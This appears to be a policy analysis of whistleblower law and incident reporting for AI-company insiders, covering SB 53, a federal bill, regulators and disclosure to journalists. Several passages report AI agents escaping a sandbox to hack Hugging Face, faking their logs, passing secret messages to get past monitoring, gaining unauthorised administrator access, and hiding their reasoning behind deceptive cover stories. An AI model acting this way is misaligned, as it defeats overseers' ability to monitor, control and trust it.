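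Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation. The commission does not have to show that a clause kept anyone quiet, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an AIWI analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026). That makes the rule one of the few in the US that target attempts to silence people rather than punishment after they have spoken. But it protects only communication with the SEC, so it does not help an employee who wants to warn a health agency.

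Other securities laws protect people from retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended it to employees of those companies' contractors. The Dodd-Frank Act adds double back pay, but *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) limited this to people who had reported to the SEC before the retaliation. Neither law protects a report just because it describes a danger, but they may apply if a company has told investors that its safeguards work when its own tests show they don't.

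Equity makes the risk of reporting more frightening at AI companies than elsewhere. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Staff receive equity on a schedule and can sell it only at certain times, so an employee may have several years' salary tied up in the company. US courts have not settled whether someone who loses unvested equity through retaliation can recover it. Arbitration clauses add to the pressure by sending disputes to private hearings, so the public may never learn the facts.

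SB 53 bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. In Britain any such term is void, and under the EU Directive nobody can sign away their rights, even through an arbitration clause agreed in advance.

Trade secret law applies regardless of what the contract says. Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. A covered employee in California could therefore be protected from dismissal for reporting a lawful but catastrophic risk and still face a trade secret claim over the details. It is safer to describe the danger without including code or weights, and to have a lawyer review the report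 first.

### One danger and four people

Suppose four people learn that a frontier developer's model can guide an untrained user through making a pathogen that could kill thousands. The developer has broken no law and no published promise. All four have reasonable grounds for their belief, and the danger meets SB 53's test. Two of them, a safety evaluator and an infrastructure engineer, are employees of the developer in San Francisco. The third is a contractor, also in San Francisco, who does freelance testing for an outside assessor. The fourth is a researcher who works for the developer's British subsidiary in London. The table shows whether a whistleblower statute protects each of them.

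| Person | Telling a manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | No |
| Infrastructure engineer | Only if their duties make them a covered employee | Only if their duties make them a covered employee | No |
| Contractor at an outside assessor | No | No | No |
| London researcher | Yes, if they reasonably believe that harm is likely | Yes, if the body is on the government's list for such dangers | Only on strict conditions |

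The engineer's position is the least certain. If they help guard the model's weights, they can argue that they manage the risk of a critical safety incident. That argument is much weaker if they only keep the training cluster running, and they may not find out whether the law protects them until after they lose the job. The same engineer in New York or Illinois would not need that argument, because the general laws there cover ordinary employees who report serious dangers.

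Small changes to the facts would also help the engineer. For example, if the developer had publicly denied that the model had this ability, the engineer could report a suspected false statement under section 1102.5.

New York law would probably not protect the contractor. It covers independent contractors, but it protects disclosures about a practice "of the employer", and the danger here comes from the assessor's client. None of these US laws clearly stops a developer from ending an assessor's access because one of the assessor's testers spoke up, so the contractor's best hope of protection is the terms of the assessment.

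### The federal bill

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, would give AI workers throughout the country the same minimum protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report one of three things:

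- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let others, including foreign entities, steal or acquire AI technology.

The person needs only a reasonable belief and may tell a superior, a regulator, the US attorney general or a member of Congress. Someone who suffers retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Neither a confidentiality agreement nor an arbitration clause signed in advance could take these rights away. The San Francisco engineer would have clear protection for reports inside the company and to regulators if the developer had failed to deal with the danger.

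The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center among 22 groups that wrote to the chairman of the committee handling the bill to support it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. The bill would still need a Republican president's signature.

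Gitau and colleagues support the bill, and in July 2026 they set out what they would change. Their main criticisms are these:

- **The company's response.** A whistleblower would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define the phrase, so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence.
- **State law.** Reporting a violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not count.
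- **Outside assessors.** Someone who tests a model for an independent organisation is not the developer's employee or contractor, and so falls outside the bill.
- **Helping and refusing.** The bill does not expressly protect a colleague who helps with a disclosure, or an employee who refuses an unlawful order.
- **Money and visas.** It does not mention equity, and it does not stop an employer from withdrawing sponsorship for a foreign worker's visa.
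- **Silence before the report.** It makes confidentiality terms unenforceable against people who have made a protected disclosure, but does not forbid terms that frighten others out of making one.
- **Sanctions.** It contains no fines for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, as well as criminal penalties for the managers responsible.
- **The public.** Nobody who goes to the press would have protection, whatever the danger.

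The omission of outside assessors looks the most serious, because they may see that a company has reported its results selectively. Similar gaps have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Senators Patrick Leahy and Grassley complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress had to amend the law to cover such employees.

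The objection to "appropriately respond" is also strong, but the phrase has a purpose. At a frontier developer, somebody is already working on almost every serious danger. Without a limit like this, an employee could claim protection for reporting a known and well-managed risk to the government. Defining an adequate response might work better than deleting the phrase.

### The case against wider protection

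Trade secrets are the strongest reason to limit which disclosures the law protects. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a rival's weights and algorithms by hiring people who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Security is a second reason, since a public account of a dangerous capability might help criminals or hostile states reproduce it.

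Both arguments are strongest against disclosure to the public. An official who receives a report in confidence isn't building a product that could use it, though the agency has to be able to keep it secure. LawAI therefore suggests a secure government channel, and notes that protecting only reports made through that channel would do the most to address companies' concerns. AIWI wants the law to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch concede that this would be unprecedented in the US.

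Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who reasonably believe that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation. That condition is too loose as it stands. Many employees at any large company could honestly say they expect one or the other, so the exception could cover most leaks. The other two conditions are easier to defend.

Employers also have reason to worry about cost and unfounded reports. A test based on danger makes disputes over judgement more likely, and the company has to pay for the inquiry even if the employee is wrong. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. That would help honest whistleblowers, but it would also give someone who expects dismissal a reason to file a report first. New York courts can make an employee pay the employer's legal costs if a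 claim has no basis in law or fact. Ganz and Koch would let only employees recover costs, since having to pay a large company's lawyers could deter people with sound claims.

Requiring a reasonable belief already excludes the most far-fetched reports, and LawAI considers whistleblower laws a minimal burden on industry. The arguments against wider protection don't justify excluding all reports of dangers that break no law, since New York and Illinois already protect such reports by employees of every kind.

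### Whether Congress could remove state protections

Other proposals in Congress would override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act, which would suspend for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. It would leave in place state rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. The draft also contains whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

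The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". At that time, none of the bills had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state safety duties with federal ones, had not yet had a hearing.

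If Congress overrode state frontier laws, the risk to whistleblowers would depend on which state law they rely on. SB 53's protection for covered employees applies only to frontier developers, so an override could well remove it. Section 1102.5 and the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois apply to all kinds of employers and would probably survive. But section 1102.5 covers only reports about violations of law. If Congress suspended SB 53's transparency duties, California employees could no longer rely on section 1102.5 to report a breach of them, unless Congress had enacted federal duties to take their place. An override that came into force before the federal safety duties and whistleblower protections would therefore leave a gap in protection, widest in California.

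President Trump's executive order of December 2025 has not removed any of these protections. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order directs federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding grants from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an employee in California can rely on SB 53 until Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

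## Reporting to a government body

Some government agencies can order a company to hand over its records and take it to court if it refuses, which neither a compliance office nor a journalist can do. But not every agency that accepts reports about AI has that power. In California, the Attorney General can demand documents, while companies send their own reports to a different office.

### Where an insider can send a report

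For an employee in California, the Attorney General is usually the better choice. SB 53 lets covered employees use the office's whistleblower hotline, which also takes calls from anyone who knows of a possible violation of law. The office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. It can issue subpoenas, and only it can sue for penalties under SB 53.

The other office is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Developers and members of the public can file reports through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An insider should know two things before using it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but it merely "may" review those from the public. And Cal OES is not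 on SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports, so a safety evaluator who reports a lawful danger through the portal may have no protection. (Section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who reported a violation of law there.)

| Body | How to report | Anonymity | Expertise | Power to demand documents | What it makes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Hotline | Identity confidential during initial review | Mainly legal | Yes, by subpoena | Anonymised yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, from 2027 |
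| Cal OES | Online portal | Confidential, with no promise of anonymity | Cybersecurity and emergencies | None in SB 53 | Anonymised yearly report on incidents, from 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Online whistleblower tool | Yes, with a way to answer follow-up questions | Includes AI specialists | Yes, and it can test models itself | No duty to publish individual reports |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Online or on paper | Yes, but an anonymous person needs a lawyer to claim an award | Law, accounting and finance | Yes, by subpoena | Enforcement actions, and awards without names |

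In November 2025, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened a whistleblower tool that accepts reports in any official EU language. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office is the only one of the four bodies in the table whose main work is AI, so it needs the least explanation of what a checkpoint is or why a test result matters.

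The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to people whose tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. It deals with what companies tell investors, so a report has to connect the danger to a statement that investors relied on. A report that only describes a frightening test result probably wouldn't lead to action.

New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's law lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency as well as the Attorney General, and it requires annual outside audits of large developers. Neither law is in force yet, so neither system has a track record.

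The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the government institutes that know most about testing frontier models. They test by agreement with the companies and cannot order a developer to hand over a model or a document. An insider could still tell them something useful, and the American centre, as part of the Commerce Department, would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. But the centre could only ask the company about a tip or pass it to an agency with legal powers.

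Individual legislators are in a similar position. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### What companies must report themselves

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The statute does not require logs, transcripts or an analysis of the cause.

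If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public health agency. The deadline for telling Cal OES is still 15 days, so it might learn of the most urgent incidents later than another agency.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they tell Cal OES in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. No other part of the law gives the state regular information about models that may never be released to the public. But the state sees only the summary, and the company writes both the summary and the assessment.

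New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, according to CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, *Toward a Federal Framework*. New York's amended law otherwise follows California's closely, so New York officials may learn sooner about much the same small set of events.

The EU asks for more detail. Under its Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

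- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what these reports must contain, including the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. Signatories also have to monitor outside sources such as news coverage and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to them.

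Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report explains how the company assessed the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. The Act still requires developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but they do not have to follow the Code's timetable.

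### An incident that did not count

The Hugging Face break-in was the first public test of California's definition. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. On that reading, the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

Most of the definition clearly did not apply to the break-in. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or injured, and nobody was. The break-in also did not cause harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

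That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. The law excludes such deception only when it appears during a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

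METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published, and there is no public sign that Cal OES looked at the question again. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law requires but does not define. The state's reading is defensible but not the only reasonable one, and the company makes the first judgement.

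Late amendments to the bill limited reportable incidents largely to actual harm, made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, defines an incident more broadly, as an event that "did or could have caused harm". Aviation reporting in the United States also includes near misses. Pilots report them to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate pilots and removes names before releasing the reports.

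The law also doesn't require developers to report incidents with models trained below the compute threshold, however capable, but only encourages them to do so. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comment on who should count as a frontier developer. The department must send the Legislature its first recommendations on these definitions by January 1, 2027.

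### Checking one report against another

Companies' reports and insiders' reports are most useful together, because officials can use each to find omissions in the other. For example, an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet. If a team member had called the Attorney General with the date, the model and a description of what the agents did, officials could have asked Cal OES whether OpenAI had filed anything about it. If OpenAI had not, they could have subpoenaed the logs for those days and asked who decided that the event was not reportable.

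A precise tip helps investigators because a company can respond to a broad demand while revealing little. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the break-in and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the cases. Someone who had worked on one of those cases could tell the state which records to request.

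The complaint's count of loss-of-control incidents exceeds OpenAI's public count by more than 50. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The difference does not mean that OpenAI hid 50 attacks, because many of the incidents may have been minor and no court has tested the complaint's claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had found.

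A company's filings can also help officials judge an insider's report. If a developer has already described an incident and its fix, an employee who knows only about the incident may be raising a concern that the company has dealt with. Employees outside the small group that prepares these filings usually cannot know what has been reported, so they cannot safely assume that someone else has told the state.

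SB 53 allows some of this comparison. The Attorney General and Cal OES may each pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to other state agencies, the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. The clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to see them. If an employee tells the Attorney General that the company's latest summary left out a bad test result, the law provides no procedure for the two offices to compare the employee's report with the summary.

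If the definition does not cover the event, the comparison fails and the company broke no reporting rule by staying silent. The insider's account must then support another claim, such as a misleading public statement or a breach of the company's safety framework. Bonta's suit alleges both, but under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proved, far below the $1 million that SB 53 allows.

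### Secrecy, staff and penalties

By early December 2026, no company's incident report under SB 53 was public, and neither was any penalty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. The EU AI Office had not published any company's incident report either, and it had gained the power to impose fines only four months earlier.

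The lack of public filings is partly by design. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) warned that lawmakers might also receive redacted versions. The Legislature reasoned that disclosing such reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A company may well also put less into a report that it expects to see in a newspaper. But without access to the reports, outsiders have to trust both the company that wrote them and the agency that read them.

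The annual reports will help a little. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' disclosures. A count of zero incidents would be hard to interpret, since it could mean a safe year, a narrow definition of an incident or companies that failed to file. It would look more worrying if the Attorney General had received a dozen employee reports in the same year.

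Staffing is harder to judge from outside. Reports to Cal OES go to the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff may understand break-ins well but have little experience with models that behave differently when they detect a test. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incoming incident reports as one of the state's main early decisions. They also think California will have to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to the study has since joined Cal OES, and another Anthropic.

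The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large. The EU's 3% penalty would be $15 million for a company with that revenue. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents in California, but the penalty applies only to large ones, so a small company that has trained a very powerful model could keep quiet about an incident without facing a fine under SB 53.

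### Proposals to widen the duty

Newsom responded to the break-ins in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted to require companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting proposals, published in November, would also cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

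The wider definition matters much more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, so a 48-hour limit would have changed nothing. A duty to report losses of control could have applied to the earlier signs. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's models had reached the web by May 26 and that an internal team noticed. Even under the existing 15-day deadline, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack.

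OpenAI now wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This proposal would cover what happened to Hugging Face. It would probably not cover another episode in the state's complaint, in which swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, because no third party was the victim. Regulators have at least as much reason to know about that episode.

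A broad definition could also bury serious incidents. If companies must report every agent that strays outside its instructions, Cal OES could receive hundreds of reports and miss an important one. Tiers like the EU's would help, with a quick notice for serious cases and a periodic list of the rest. If the company showed insiders the list, they could also compare it with what they have seen.

Newsom wants the Legislature to act before he leaves office. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on November 23 Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Legislators can introduce new bills starting December 7. Until they change the law, a company will not have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face to California.

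## Going to journalists or the public

California keeps insiders' reports out of its public records, so someone who reports a danger to the Attorney General may never see it discussed publicly. An insider who goes to the press or the public can get the danger discussed, but usually loses legal protection.

### What each form costs the speaker

| Form | Cost to the speaker | What outsiders can check |
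|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Low for anonymous signatories, higher for current staff who give their names | Who signed, and usually few facts |
| Signed resignation | Salary and any equity that has not vested | The person's role and time at the company |
| Named interview | The job, if they still have it, and perhaps a lawsuit over confidentiality | Their answers to follow-up questions |
| Anonymous source | Nothing at first, then perhaps the job if the company works out who spoke | Only what the reporter can confirm elsewhere |
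| Leaked document | The same, plus a possible trade secret claim | The text, if it is genuine |

Two resignations in February 2026, which Tech Brew (2026) covered, show that employees can describe some concerns in public more specifically than others. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in the *New York Times*. She could be specific because the plan was already public. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". A person worried about an unreleased model can usually speak only in general terms like Sharma's, because the details are confidential.

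Anonymity can fail. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers reportedly began with a leak investigation.

### How a reporter checks a claim

An engineer might want to tell a reporter that a model disabled its own monitoring during a test and that the company kept training it. Before the engineer says anything important, the two should agree on whether the reporter may use the information, quote it, or describe the engineer's job. The reporter has no obligation to accept such terms afterwards.

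The reporter then confirms that the engineer works where they say they do and finds out how they know what they claim. An engineer who read the log is a much better source than one who only heard about it from a colleague. The reporter can use details such as the model's internal name, the date and the team to look for a second person who saw the log independently, since someone who heard the story from the engineer can't corroborate it.

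A screenshot of a transcript proves little, since anyone can fake one. Outside experts can tell the reporter whether the behaviour is plausible, but not whether it happened. Before publication, the reporter puts the specific claims to the company, which may correct a mistake, supply context or issue a denial that others can check against later evidence.

News organisations also limit what they will publish from unnamed sources. The Associated Press requires the material to be information rather than opinion, and the source to be in a position to know it. By that standard, an anonymous source could be used to report that a model hid its reasoning in a test, but not that the executives care only about money.

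Checking whether a leaked document is real can expose the source. In 2017 The Intercept, a news site, showed the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to confirm that it was real. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it. Records showed that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site. She went to prison. A careful reporter therefore describes a document instead of showing it, and leaves out details that only a few people knew.

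The source should use a personal device and an encrypted messaging app, away from the company's network. As few people as possible in the newsroom should know the source's name. California's constitution protects journalists from being held in contempt of court for refusing to identify a source, but in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the US Supreme Court held that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to testify to a federal grand jury. The company may be able to identify the source without the reporter's help, because its systems record who opened the leaked file.

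### Lawyers and support groups

A lawyer can tell an insider which facts their contract covers, whether it would be safer to go to an agency first, and what to cut from a draft statement. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, which means a court will not force either side to reveal them. This protection doesn't generally cover conversations with a campaigner or a charity's caseworker, so it makes sense to speak to the lawyer first.

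Several nonprofits help whistleblowers. AIWI, which runs the anonymous question service Third Opinion, specialises in helping AI insiders. Psst runs an encrypted "digital safe" where technology workers can store what they know, and its lawyers look for others with similar concerns so that nobody has to come forward alone. The Signals Network offers legal, psychological and media support. Whistleblower Aid, a legal group, represented Frances Haugen, who took internal Facebook research to the SEC and the press in 2021. None of them can replace lost equity or make a disclosure lawful.

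### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

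The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no interference with critics' vested equity.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture in which staff may raise risks with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
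4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth goes furthest, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

The letter contained almost no new facts about dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized such "opaque open letters" for failing to connect large fears to particular products and decisions. It found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later told the newspaper that small tests of Bing had used an early version of GPT-4, which largely confirmed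 the claim.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it pointed to its anonymous hotline. The company was already dropping the worst terms of its exit agreements, so the letter deserves little credit for that. OpenAI has done little to meet the fourth request, since most unauthorised disclosures still count as misconduct under its current policy.

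### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X in early September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon feared that competition would force Anthropic to cut corners later, but he did not allege a particular violation. He had been at the company for only four months and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

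Outsiders could at least check whether his colleagues held the beliefs he described, because two of them said so under their own names. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were more worried. These statements were more informative than the resignation because they came from people who still had access and had something to lose by speaking.

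Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and President Trump called such proposals a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

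Amodei's call came after Coxon spoke out, but both companies had already begun to change course. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a "critical" risk threshold. By the time Coxon resigned, according to Nolan, both companies had also taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The break-ins probably mattered more than the resignation, though the publicity may have made it easier for executives to say in public what their staff were already saying.

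David Robinson, who was more senior, explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him admitting that quitting in public over safety had become "something of a cliché".

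Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this worked for chatbots but is too dangerous for agents that act in the world. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), a radio interview, he compared AI companies with commercial aviation, where if a tired mechanic checks the wrong box, other safeguards catch the mistake before it causes a crash. He said AI companies have not yet built that kind of redundancy. He wanted them to bring in safety experts from other fields, and to develop a better science of how models behave unobserved before creating much more capable ones.

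His main evidence was the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's later disclosures of misbehaving agents, both already public. The new information was that the person responsible for telling the public about OpenAI's safety work no longer thought the work was good enough. Readers can weigh that professional judgement by his experience, but they cannot verify it as they could a log.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so on September 28, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The company's spokesperson also described improvements to security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. OpenAI presented these improvements as already under way, so it is hard to credit the essay with any of them.

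### The Axios report of November 24, 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios story, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The story relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said the models had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources also described a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

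This was more newsworthy than either resignation because it described the behaviour of systems that the public cannot examine. Parts of it match what people have said on the record. Coxon had told Axios in September that models know when researchers are testing them and think about it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching. Mills also points to public signs of the models' power, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician obtained with an unreleased version of Claude.

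The central claim is harder to test. Readers do not learn which model hid its reasoning, how often, or under what instructions, so they cannot tell whether this was a rare failure in a deliberately hostile test or routine behaviour. The two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate is real, but weaker evidence of what the models did. They were people "familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the companies, and several may have been passing on the same few results.

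Neither company's quoted reply denied the claims. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the story included no executive's response to the allegation that leaders would put profits first.

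The first effects were political. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year. Governor Newsom had already asked, a day before the story, for a new California law within 30 days. The companies could respond by keeping their strongest models in-house, but the risks from internal use would remain and fewer outsiders would be able to study the models.

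### Who exposed corporate frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) offers the best comparison from outside AI. The researchers began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the US between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that courts had dismissed, those that had settled for under $3 million, and several other kinds. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first revealed it.

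| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

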